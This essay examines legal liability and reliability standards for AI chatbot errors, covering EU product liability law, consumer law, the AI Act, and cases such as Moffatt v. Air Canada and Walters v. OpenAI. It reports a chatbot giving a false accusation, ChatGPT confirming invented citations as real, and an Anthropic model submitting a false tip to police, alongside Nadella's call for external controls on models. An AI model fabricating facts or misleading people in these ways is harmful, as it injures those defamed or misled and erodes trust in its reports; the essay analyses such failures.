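The EU's 1985 product liability law left it unclear whether software was a product. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer and covers free products if a business supplies them.

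The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The old law covers products from before that date, so neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December" in May to close this gap.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Greece. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before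 parliament on 4 December. Private parties normally can't use an EU directive to sue each other until national law implements it, so people injured in Austria may have to wait for rights that people in Germany will have next week.

The start date also matters for models already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI released their current public models in November, so the old law may still apply to them. Providers often replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, and it isn't obvious when that creates a new product.

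A product is defective under the directive if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers the product's foreseeable uses, including some careless ones, and whether it can keep learning after its release. Writing bad poems doesn't make a chatbot defective, because the test concerns safety, not usefulness. A product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a user couldn't win a claim just by showing that a rival model hallucinates less.

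A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although some countries, such as Finland, don't allow this defence. The defence would be difficult to use for hallucinations, since the makers publish figures on them.

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court presumes that the product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. In the subpostmasters' cases, by contrast, the court presumed that the computer worked.

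The directive's main limit is the kind of loss it covers. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and destruction of data they don't use for work. The directive could cover the loss if an agent deletes someone's only copies of their family photos, but it wouldn't if the agent deletes a company's customer records.

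It also excludes purely financial losses, such as those from a bad investment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about JPMorgan, which requires clients to bear any losses its AI agent causes. Illingworth could claim nothing for the invented 27% because it didn't injure him or damage his property.

Some politicians want a further law. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new rules, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative". The new directive already covers AI products that injure people the way a charger might, but chatbots more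 often cause losses that it leaves out, which is a stronger argument for another law.

### Is a false answer a product or just information?

Even the user who ate the poisonous mushroom might not win a claim under the directive, because its preamble says that information, such as the contents of e-books and media files, is not a product.

Courts have long distinguished between a printed publication and the information in it. An Austrian newspaper, *Krone*, once advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product under the old product liability law, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper.

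A US appeals court reached a similar result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, since pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be a product too.

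A chatbot resembles both the book and the chart. The user reads its answer like a book, which favours treating the answer as information. But the software generates that answer when the user asks, and the directive's preamble says that software can cause damage "through its execution". The preamble also says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

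The mother of a boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, a chatbot company. In May 2025 an American judge let her product liability claims proceed if they concerned defects in the app, but not if they concerned the ideas or expressions in it. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed this distinction.

That distinction is hard to apply to hallucinations, because the defect in the software is that it produces false statements. The case for liability seems stronger when a company sells a chatbot for a safety-critical purpose, such as identifying mushrooms, because giving those answers is the product's main function. It seems weaker for a general chatbot that someone happens to ask about mushrooms. European courts will have to decide how far the directive applies to language models that only produce text.

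An agent's actions raise less of a problem. If an agent deletes files, the software causes the damage directly, without anyone having to believe what it wrote.

### What a customer can demand

Consumer contract law covers quality as well as safety. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to meet the standard a reasonable person would consider satisfactory, given its description, price and other relevant circumstances. The content must also match its description and be fit for any purpose the customer told the seller about. These rights generally depend on the customer having paid, so someone who uses only a free chatbot may not have them. If a court treated a chatbot as a service, the seller would instead have to use reasonable care and skill in providing it, so the company's conduct would matter again.

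The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive covers digital content and digital services, and usually applies even if the customer provides personal data instead of paying. The product must match the contract and have the quality and performance that are normal for products of its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect.

A paying customer could therefore complain, without showing any injury, about a chatbot that invents sources. But "normal for products of the same type" is a modest standard when every chatbot hallucinates. A court might well find a breach if one chatbot was much less accurate than its competitors, or if the seller had promised that it wouldn't invent sources. It would be less likely to find a breach over an error rate that all chatbots share. The UK government's notes on the 2015 Act say that a reasonable person might expect some bugs in complex software.

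The usual remedies are also modest. The seller has to fix the problem or, if that fails, refund some or all of the price. A refund of a £20 subscription doesn't help much if the chatbot's mistake cost the user £2,000, though other rules may allow a claim for damages.

### The AI Act's accuracy duty

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that explicitly requires accuracy. Under Article 15, "high-risk" AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

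Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. Software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses a person's credit generally counts as high-risk, but a general chatbot normally doesn't. The Act sets no minimum accuracy percentage, since an error rate that is acceptable for one use could be intolerable for another.

The duty is not yet in force. EU authorities began enforcing other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, including new transparency rules (EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment were due on the same day, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 in a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus. The same package moved the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

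Once the duty applies, it may also help people who sue. Under the new product liability directive, a court presumes a defect if a product doesn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Article 15 could be such a rule for an AI system that controls a machine, but it would do little to help a rejected job applicant, whose loss the directive doesn't cover.

### Air Canada's chatbot

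The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is about negligence. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto for $1,630.36 in total and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, because its actual policy didn't allow claims after travel.

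Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, it had not taken that care, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its chatbot's answer. Rivers ordered the airline to pay interest, fees and $650.88 in damages, which was the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost.

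Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what it said.

Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust that page more than the chatbot.

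The decision is sensible, but it proves less than people often claim. The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today notes, so its decisions don't bind other judges. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it had used. Moffatt consulted it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it probably gave scripted answers and may not have used a language model. Air Canada also relied on contract terms it never produced, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether a disclaimer would have protected the airline.

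The central point holds despite those gaps. A company can look up the right answer to a customer's question about its own prices, and the customer has little reason to doubt what it says. The case for liability would be much the same if a language model had invented the refund policy.

### False accusations

Defamation law protects people from false statements that damage their reputation. A person harmed by a chatbot's false statement may never have used the chatbot, and so may not have seen its warnings or accepted its terms.

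*Walters v. OpenAI* began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. He first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary, then gave ChatGPT a link to the document. It replied that it couldn't open links, but after several more attempts it described a case, unrelated to the real lawsuit, in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and Walters sued OpenAI.

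A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three grounds, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't read the document, OpenAI had repeatedly warned of errors, and Riehl didn't believe the accusation. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it knew the statement was false or probably false, which is the stricter standard for public figures. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm.

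Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it invented things. The judge disagreed, because this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however much care it took. That reasoning follows from the negligence test, which depends on how carefully the developer acted. It doesn't show that strict liability would be unfair, since product liability law already imposes it for physical harm.

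The court's treatment of warnings is more doubtful. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits a story may not be true, and said "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" shouldn't defeat a libel claim (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). The law professor Eric Goldman thought the lawsuit was terrible, but he points out in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such warnings are enough, nobody will win a case of this kind. He also observes that the court judged OpenAI by industry practice, which OpenAI largely sets itself.

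Riehl knew the accusation was false, so we can't learn much from the case about a reader who believes a false accusation. Walters would have had a much stronger claim if a radio station had read the summary, believed it and cancelled his programme.

Courts in 2026 have been more willing to hold AI companies responsible. The Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google because its AI Overviews had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies, and that none of the pages it linked to connected the publishers to these practices. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement rather than a list of other people's statements. Google argued that users could check the results, but the court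 didn't accept that this was their responsibility. In 2025, a Hamburg court had made a similar order against xAI after its chatbot Grok made a false claim about a campaign group's funding.

The Munich and Georgia courts differed on how much a reader should have to check, but they also applied different legal tests. In the Georgia case, Walters had to show that OpenAI was at fault. A German court can order a company to stop repeating a false statement even if nobody proves the company was at fault.

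The Munich order forbids particular claims that the publishers had already complained about to Google without getting a proper response. It does not require Google to guarantee that every answer is correct. Techdirt warns that some companies may withdraw their chatbots if other courts follow Munich, because nobody can give that guarantee. Google has said it will appeal.

In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements by its former chatbot Bard, which he says falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. In July a judge refused to dismiss the case (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). This doesn't contradict the Georgia ruling, since the Delaware court hasn't yet examined the evidence. Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately biased the model against him, and says the chatbot told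 him so. The judge was unwilling to rule this out without evidence about what the system could do, but a chatbot's account of its own design may be as unreliable as its other output.

### Advertised accuracy

When a company advertises a specific accuracy figure, customers have a firmer basis for their expectations, and regulators can ask for the evidence behind the figure. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a program that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general of Texas alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals.

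To support such a claim with 95% confidence, a company would need to define "severe hallucination" and check about 300,000 summaries without finding one. In a settlement announced in September 2024, Pieces agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figures in its advertising, or to have an independent auditor assess them. It denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

The US Federal Trade Commission brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the commission said independent tests had found only 53% on general writing, where a coin toss would get 50%. According to the commission, Workado had trained the tool only on academic writing, so its poor results elsewhere aren't surprising. The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about accuracy unless it has reliable evidence at the time.

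Neither case required the products to become more accurate. Pieces could keep selling a program that hallucinated as long as it described the hallucinations honestly. This kind of enforcement works best against precise numerical claims, so it may encourage companies to use vague praise instead, such as "our most reliable model yet".

### Lawyers who didn't check

Users have legal duties too, especially professionals. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000, and said that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper but that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

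US federal rules require a lawyer who signs a court document to have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. Asking a program whether a citation it produced is real doesn't satisfy that duty. In England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite non-existent cases risk referral to their regulator or proceedings for contempt of court. In one of the cases before the court, 18 of 45 citations were to decisions that didn't exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. That September, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were invented.

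The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by an AI. It contained about 120 cases in May 2025 and had passed 1,000 by spring 2026. Many involve people without a lawyer, and not all ended in a penalty, so the total isn't a count of punished lawyers. The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI and check properly.

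Courts reasonably expect more checking from these lawyers than the tribunal expected from Moffatt, a grieving customer asking an airline about its own policy. Lawyers owe a duty to the court and the client, and they have the training and databases to look up a case in a minute or two.

### What a warning can excuse

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" protects a company least when somebody is hurt. Under the product liability directive, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and companies can't exclude their liability by contract. A warning is still part of how a company presents its product, so a court can consider it when deciding what safety people could expect. The court may also reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. It could decide that someone who ate a wild mushroom relying only on a chatbot's answer was careless, with or without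 the notice.

Under consumer law, a warning has to be specific to excuse a flaw. A UK seller isn't liable for a flaw that it specifically pointed out before the customer agreed to the contract. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive, the customer must also expressly and separately accept the departure from the normal standard. A general warning under a chat box probably meets neither requirement, and "as is" terms can't remove these rights.

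A warning can make it less reasonable for a user to rely on bad advice. If Air Canada's chatbot had displayed a warning that it couldn't confirm refund rules and that only the linked page was correct, Moffatt's claim would have been much weaker. A vague notice would have helped less, because the airline had put the chatbot there to answer customers' questions.

A warning to readers does little for the person a chatbot defames. It may stop some readers from believing the accusation, as it did with Riehl, but it can't undo the harm if others do. A disclaimer in small print can't excuse a false claim of 98% accuracy either. A warning makes things worse for a lawyer who files invented cases, because it shows that the lawyer had reason to check them.

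The Georgia court gave weight to OpenAI's general disclaimers, but the most useful warning in that case was specific. Before it described the lawsuit, ChatGPT told Riehl that it couldn't open the document.

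## Should language models be judged as software, as people or by the task?

Courts can settle a dispute about a chatbot without saying how reliable chatbots in general should be, but companies that build products on language models and people who use them at work need a general standard. Some writers would hold the models to the standard of software. Others would treat them like fallible colleagues, and still others think they are a new kind of tool that needs its own standard.

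### As software

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (August 2024) that capability and reliability are different. An AI travel agent that books trips to the right place 90% of the time is capable but not reliable, and they expect it to fail as a product.

Narayanan and Kapoor use chatbots heavily and work around the errors almost automatically. They think this habit made AI developers slow to see the problem, because developers hoped everyone else would learn to do the same. They conclude that companies will instead have to adapt AI to users' expectations by making it behave like traditional software. They say this means working "deterministically", but a deterministic system can still give wrong results, such as booking the wrong trip for a traveller.

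The company can also deal with errors much better than its customers can. It can test a travel agent on 10,000 bookings and fix what it finds for everyone at once. A family that books two trips a year could take years to find out how often the product goes wrong.

The programmer Glyph Lefkowitz makes a related demand in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, from September 2026. He objects that chatbots display notices telling users to check for mistakes but give them no tools for doing so. He thinks the notices are meant to shift responsibility to the user, who is constantly tempted to skip the check because skipping it is one of the quickest ways to save time.

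He would replace the notice with a two-column worksheet. The model's claims would go on the left, each with a large checkbox, and users would write on the right how they had checked them. For research questions, the product would show a list of sources with dates and, if possible, authors. An ordinary program would copy the relevant passage word for word from each source. Any summary by the model would appear underneath in small type, at least until the user confirmed it.

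The copied passages in this proposal would help more than the checkboxes because they make checking quicker. People can tick a box without checking the claim, as most have done with terms and conditions, and checking a worksheet with 40 claims would take 80 minutes at two minutes a claim.

The main difficulty with a software standard is that people use language models for work that conventional software can't do. If summarisers had to be as dependable as spreadsheets, there would be none. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves called it an open question whether anyone can build a deterministic system from components that behave randomly. Some legal technology companies had already advertised "hallucination-free" products, but those claims were premature.

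A defender of the software standard can reply that a company doesn't have to promise that its product will do everything the model attempts. The standard would then apply only to what the company does promise, such as summaries without invented numbers. Benedict Evans, in *Are better models better?* (January 2025), describes companies doing something like this when they automate office work by putting the model inside conventional software that controls what goes in and what comes out.

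This seems right for products with a narrow purpose. It is less useful when somebody can ask a general chatbot about anything, since the company can't write a specific promise for every question. Supervision has limits too. A travel agent could ask the customer to confirm every step, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that too many interruptions will annoy people.

### As a colleague

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, reached the opposite conclusion in 2023, when he wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that AI is bad software but "pretty good people". Customers would be unhappy with a bank whose program mostly worked but sometimes scolded them for making a withdrawal, sometimes stole their money, and sometimes invested it well without being asked. He argues that people get better results from a language model when they deal with it as they would with a person, though he doesn't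 claim that models are sentient.

Some of Mollick's examples have aged badly. He advised readers not to expect good mathematics from a model without a calculator, but models have since proved some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. His advice about checking has lasted better. He wouldn't send out an intern's work without looking it over, unless he had worked with the intern long enough to know he didn't need to. The person who delegates the work stays responsible for it, so he thinks AI is most useful in fields the user already knows something about.

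*With AI, are we automating?* makes the same point by distinguishing automating from delegating. People automate a job with a tool and leave it to run until something breaks. When they delegate to other people, they expect them to fill in missing instructions, ask questions and sometimes make mistakes. The essay counts even tagging and translation as delegation, because doing them well takes judgement. It warns that a 5% failure rate can be overwhelming when nobody supervises the work. At that rate, a model that tags 2,000 documents a day mislabels 100.

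In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, according to Constantin (2026) in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. His concern is that a model, like anyone with access to important systems, can make a mistake or come under an attacker's control, though he doesn't think the models are malicious. Companies already limit the damage that powerful employees can do by verifying identities, restricting access and keeping records. Nadella would apply such controls from outside the model, and he would never let a model check its own work.

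Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026) connects Nadella's post to incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed. In one, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case. Microsoft sells security software, so it has an interest in this advice, but the advice still looks sound. It is also stricter than Mollick's. A manager may stop checking an intern's work after a good year, whereas a bank can require a second signature even from a director who has worked there for 30 years.

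The comparison with a colleague is weakest when something goes wrong. An accountant who invents a figure can lose a job or a licence, and knowing this helps keep accountants careful. A model has neither to lose, but its users may. Courts have held lawyers responsible for filing material that a chatbot invented, which gives lawyers a good reason to check its output but doesn't make the chatbot less likely to invent things.

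Colleagues also learn from correction. An intern who hears that a source is unreliable will usually stop using it, while correcting a chatbot normally does not change the underlying model. Users can partly make up for this with standing instructions, and some products save notes from earlier conversations. These help only if the model follows them, and a new version of the model may follow them differently.

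A good colleague often says "I'm not sure", and language models can do this up to a point. When Evans asked Claude for an employment statistic, it replied that it would probably hallucinate the answer and refused to try. He concluded that language models are bad at detecting when they are wrong but very good at predicting when they would probably be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found much the same difference in later agents on one of their two tests. A general warning such as "I often make mistakes with tax" is helpful, but less so than a specific one such as "I'm not sure about line 12".

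Mollick's rule about interns still holds despite these objections, because under it people keep checking until they have a reason to stop. Such a reason is hard to get with a model. A user would need about 150 correct results in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%, and would have to start again whenever the provider changed the model.

Treating models as people also doesn't settle how many errors are acceptable, because people hold each other to different standards depending on the work. Three mistakes may be forgivable in an intern's first draft but not in a prescription filled by a hospital pharmacist.

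### As something new

Evans, a technology analyst, asks whether people should keep expecting computers to be right. His essay describes a test drawn from the kind of research he does for work. He asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, how many people worked as elevator operators in the United States in 1980. The Census Bureau's figure is 21,982. ChatGPT first gave a wrong number without a source, then a different wrong number with a link to the correct document. It still got the number wrong when he supplied the document and explained where to look.

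The wrong number bothered Evans less than being unable to recognise it as wrong without doing the research himself. Paying for a better model might have made a right answer more likely, but that was no use to him because he needed an answer that was right.

He also thought the best criticism of his test was that he had chosen the wrong kind of task. New technologies are often bad at what the old ones did well and succeed by doing something else. An Apple II couldn't run without interruption the way a mainframe could, but it was still useful.

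Expectations can also change. Evans remembers a Motorola executive telling him in 2005 that people who dropped an iPod and broke it blamed themselves, while people who dropped a phone blamed its maker, even when the two had the same hardware. People later accepted phones that break when dropped and need charging every day, because those phones did so much else. So Evans asks what people would get in return if they stopped expecting computers to be right.

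One answer is to use language models for work where mistakes are easy to see, such as a draft email, or where there is no single right answer, such as an advertisement. Evans adds in *The Deep Research problem* (February 2025) that an expert using one could produce a 20-page report in a couple of hours instead of a couple of days and fix all the mistakes.

People who accepted fragile phones, though, knew the phones were fragile and could see when one broke. People who stop expecting a computer to be right accept errors that they may not be able to see or count. That trade-off is good for experts, who can find the errors, and much worse for beginners.

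### The elevator test today

GPT-4o, the model in the elevator test, is long out of date, and a newer model asked the same question may take the answer from Evans's own essay. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark with a similar task. It tested ten agents on 70 questions about US government accounts, each with one exact figure as its answer. The agents had to find the right file among 1,435 scanned documents, then the right page and row. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 64.8% of its attempts correct. It got 76.2% on the seven questions closest to Evans's, which only required reading one printed figure.

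The answer to one question is a 1945 balance in the unemployment trust fund. In the scan, a faint 8 in that number looks like a 6. Eleven of the 30 attempts were right, and 16 gave the same wrong number, which is $2,000 too low in a total of nearly $6.7 billion. An agent could work out the digit by adding up other figures on the page. But in 30 failed replies across the test, the agent reported the printed figure even though its own check had pointed to the right answer.

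Evans gave ChatGPT the document and still got a wrong number, so finding the document and reading the right figure about three times in four is a large improvement. Tambi and colleagues also made the task hard by using a method that favoured faint figures. Misread digits affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. They did not test people on the same questions. Newer models may do better, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published after the test, reports improvements in vision.

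Access to the documents seems to matter a great deal. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), an earlier test on Treasury Bulletins, reported that leading models scored below 5% from memory and below 12% with web search.

Evans would still have his original problem with Opus 5.5. About three quarters of the failed attempts in the newer test gave a wrong number instead of no number. More than a quarter of those wrong numbers were off by a single digit, an error nobody could spot without going back to the scan.

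In his February essay, Evans argues that gradual improvement can't solve this. A sample report that OpenAI used to promote its Deep Research tool put the iPhone's share of the Japanese smartphone market at 69%, while the research firm behind one of the report's two sources put it at 36%. Evans says it doesn't help if such a table is 85% right today and 91% right in the next version, because he still can't trust it, and if he has to check every number, he might as well do the work himself.

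He's right about 85% and 91%, but the argument fails at higher accuracy. Suppose a table has 20 numbers, each with the same independent chance of being right.

| Chance that each number is right | Chance that the whole table is right |
|---|---|
| 85% | 4% |
| 91% | 15% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% |

A table that is entirely right 998 times in 1,000 may well be better than one that a tired analyst compiles by hand, though Evans writes that only 100% accuracy would change everything. He had himself allowed for less than 100% a month earlier, when he wrote that models might become 99.99% accurate and that it then wouldn't necessarily matter whether they "understand". Whether 99% is enough depends on how the table will be used.

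### Do statistics excuse the errors?

Language models are statistical systems, and statistical systems make errors. This is a common defence of the models, but it doesn't show that their errors are excusable. Statistics can explain why a model makes some errors, but how many errors its maker may leave in the product and what people should use it for are separate questions.

The defence would also excuse too much. A manufacturer can't predict which of its light switches will fail, only roughly how many, so switches are statistical in this sense too. No customer would accept that as an excuse for a switch that failed one time in ten.

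People forgive errors in weather forecasts and medical tests, but these have measured error rates and agreed ways of using them. Weather services compare their forecasts with the weather that followed and publish the results. Researchers measure how many sick people a medical test misses and how many healthy people it wrongly flags.

Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test for a disease that ten of them have. The test finds nine of the ten but also flags 5% of the 990 healthy people, or about 50, so only about 15% of those who test positive are ill. A doctor who knows this orders a second test before starting treatment. The false alarms are acceptable because the first test found nine people who needed help and the second will clear most of the healthy ones. They wouldn't be acceptable if everyone who tested positive went straight to surgery, although the test would be just as statistical.

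Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract usually has no relevant error rate, because the published hallucination rates come from other questions, and no agreed second test for checking the summary. Mathematicians who accept a model's proof only after a proof checker has verified it are a rare exception.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest a better reason for tolerating errors. In advertising, fraud detection and weather forecasting, a statistical system is useful as long as it beats the best existing method. A forecast that is wrong one day in ten is useful if the old method was wrong two days in ten. But an AI travel agent competes with websites that let people pick the destination themselves, so an error rate that is acceptable in a forecast can be unacceptable in a travel agent.

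### Working out what a task can tolerate

Bowman argues in *Against Vibes* (March 2026) that nobody can say whether a model is useful without naming the task and the user. He compares the effort of writing a prompt with that of doing the work directly, and asks how hard the result is to check. When he had forgotten the name of a program he wanted to install, he asked an agent to "install that x11 fake gui thing". The request took almost no effort, and he could recognise the right one-line command when he saw it. He also spent eight hours asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a program he could have written in 300 to 400 lines, and got nothing he could use.

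A simple formula can compare the two ways of using a model, with and without a check. Let *B* be the benefit of using the model instead of the best alternative, *q* the share of results that contain an error, and *H* the harm that an undetected error does. *C* is the cost of checking one result, and *d* is the share of errors that checking catches. On average, using the model without checking is worth

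*B* − *qH*

and using it with a check is worth

*B* − *C* − *q*(1 − *d*)*H*

Suppose a shop owner uses a model to find the dates and quantities in supply contracts, which saves 30 minutes per contract. One result in 50 contains an error, and an undetected error takes ten hours, or 600 minutes, to sort out. Without checking, errors take an average of 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes per contract to sort out, so the model saves a net 18 minutes. A five-minute check that catches 90% of the errors reduces that average to 1.2 minutes, so the net saving rises to 30 − 5 − 1.2 = 23.8 minutes.

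Now suppose the document is the lease on the shop, and an undetected error loses the owner 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. If the owner uses the model without checking its work, she loses 90 minutes on average, but if she checks it, she still saves 13. If the lease is so badly written that checking takes 25 minutes, she loses 7 minutes on average even when she checks, and should do the work without the model. The table adds a case in which an error loses her only an hour.

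| Harm of an undetected error | Cost of checking | Value without checking | Value with checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 28.8 | 24.9 | Use it without checking |
| 600 minutes | 5 minutes | 18 | 23.8 | Use it and check |
| 6,000 minutes | 5 minutes | −90 | 13 | Use it and check |
| 6,000 minutes | 25 minutes | −90 | −7 | Don't use it |

The model is 98% accurate in every row, so its accuracy alone can't tell the owner what to do.

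A check is better than no check when *C* is less than *qdH*, the average harm the check prevents. In the last row, a 25-minute check prevents 108 minutes of harm, so checking is far better than not checking. The model still isn't worth using, because the 30 minutes it saves are less than the 25-minute check plus the 12 minutes of harm from errors the check misses.

The formula also explains why Evans gave up on his elevator question. He could only check the answer by repeating the research, so *C* was as large as *B*. Lefkowitz's copied passages would make *C* smaller. The travel agent's customers save a few minutes and risk a holiday in the wrong place, so an error rate of 10% is too high unless they can easily see the destination before they pay.

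The same standard can give a different verdict for a better model. In the last row, checked use becomes worthwhile once the error rate falls from 2% to below about 0.8%.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an error takes no time to fix once somebody has caught it. This assumption makes little difference at an error rate of 2%. But Opus 5.5's error rate on the Treasury questions was about 35%. A user who caught 90% of those errors and lost the whole 30-minute saving each time would lose more than nine minutes per question on average.

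It also leaves out harm to other people unless the user chooses to count it. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to summarise job applications, and an undetected error does 600 minutes' worth of harm. If only 60 of those minutes fall on the recruiter and the rest on the applicant, the recruiter's own figures match the first row of the table, where skipping the check is the better choice. Counting the applicant's share gives the second row, where the recruiter should check. Lefkowitz sees the same temptation to skip the check among programmers, who can pass a model's code to a reviewer without reading it themselves.

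Users rarely know *q*. If the true error rate on the shop owner's supply contracts is 10% instead of 2%, unchecked use goes from a gain of 18 minutes to a loss of 30, while the gain from checked use falls only from 23.8 minutes to 19. Checking therefore partly protects users from being wrong about the model, and it makes sense to check more at first than the best guess about *q* would justify.

The share of errors that a check catches isn't fixed either, because people tire of checking. Bowman points out that anyone who has to validate every command and edit will get bored. If the shop owner's attention slips and a check of the lease catches only half of the errors, using the model and checking its work goes from saving 13 minutes to losing 35.

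A more accurate model could leave its user worse off. Bowman expects that people will trust more capable models more and spot fewer of their subtle errors. Suppose a new model halves the error rate on leases to 1%, but the owner checks less carefully and catches 75% of the errors instead of 90%. The share of results with an undetected error rises from 0.2% to 0.25%, and the value of checked use falls from 13 minutes to 10. These figures are invented, but they show that a company can't assume its product has become safer to rely on just because the model makes fewer mistakes.

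Averaging can also obscure the risk of a disaster, because the formula treats a 2% chance of losing 6,000 minutes as equal to a certain loss of 120. A large company with thousands of contracts might also treat them as equal, but a shop owner who could lose the shop probably wouldn't.

Finally, the formula accounts only for the result, but sometimes people need to go through the process. Bowman sets his students exercises that thousands of programmers have already solved, because writing the program teaches them something. A correct answer from a model would not serve that purpose, however easy it was to check.

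### Stricter requirements for more autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues propose that the more an agent does on its own, the stricter its reliability requirements should be. They think coding assistants became popular despite their faults because programmers can catch mistakes by reviewing the code before using it. When a customer-service agent issues a refund, no person reviews it first. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acted without review.

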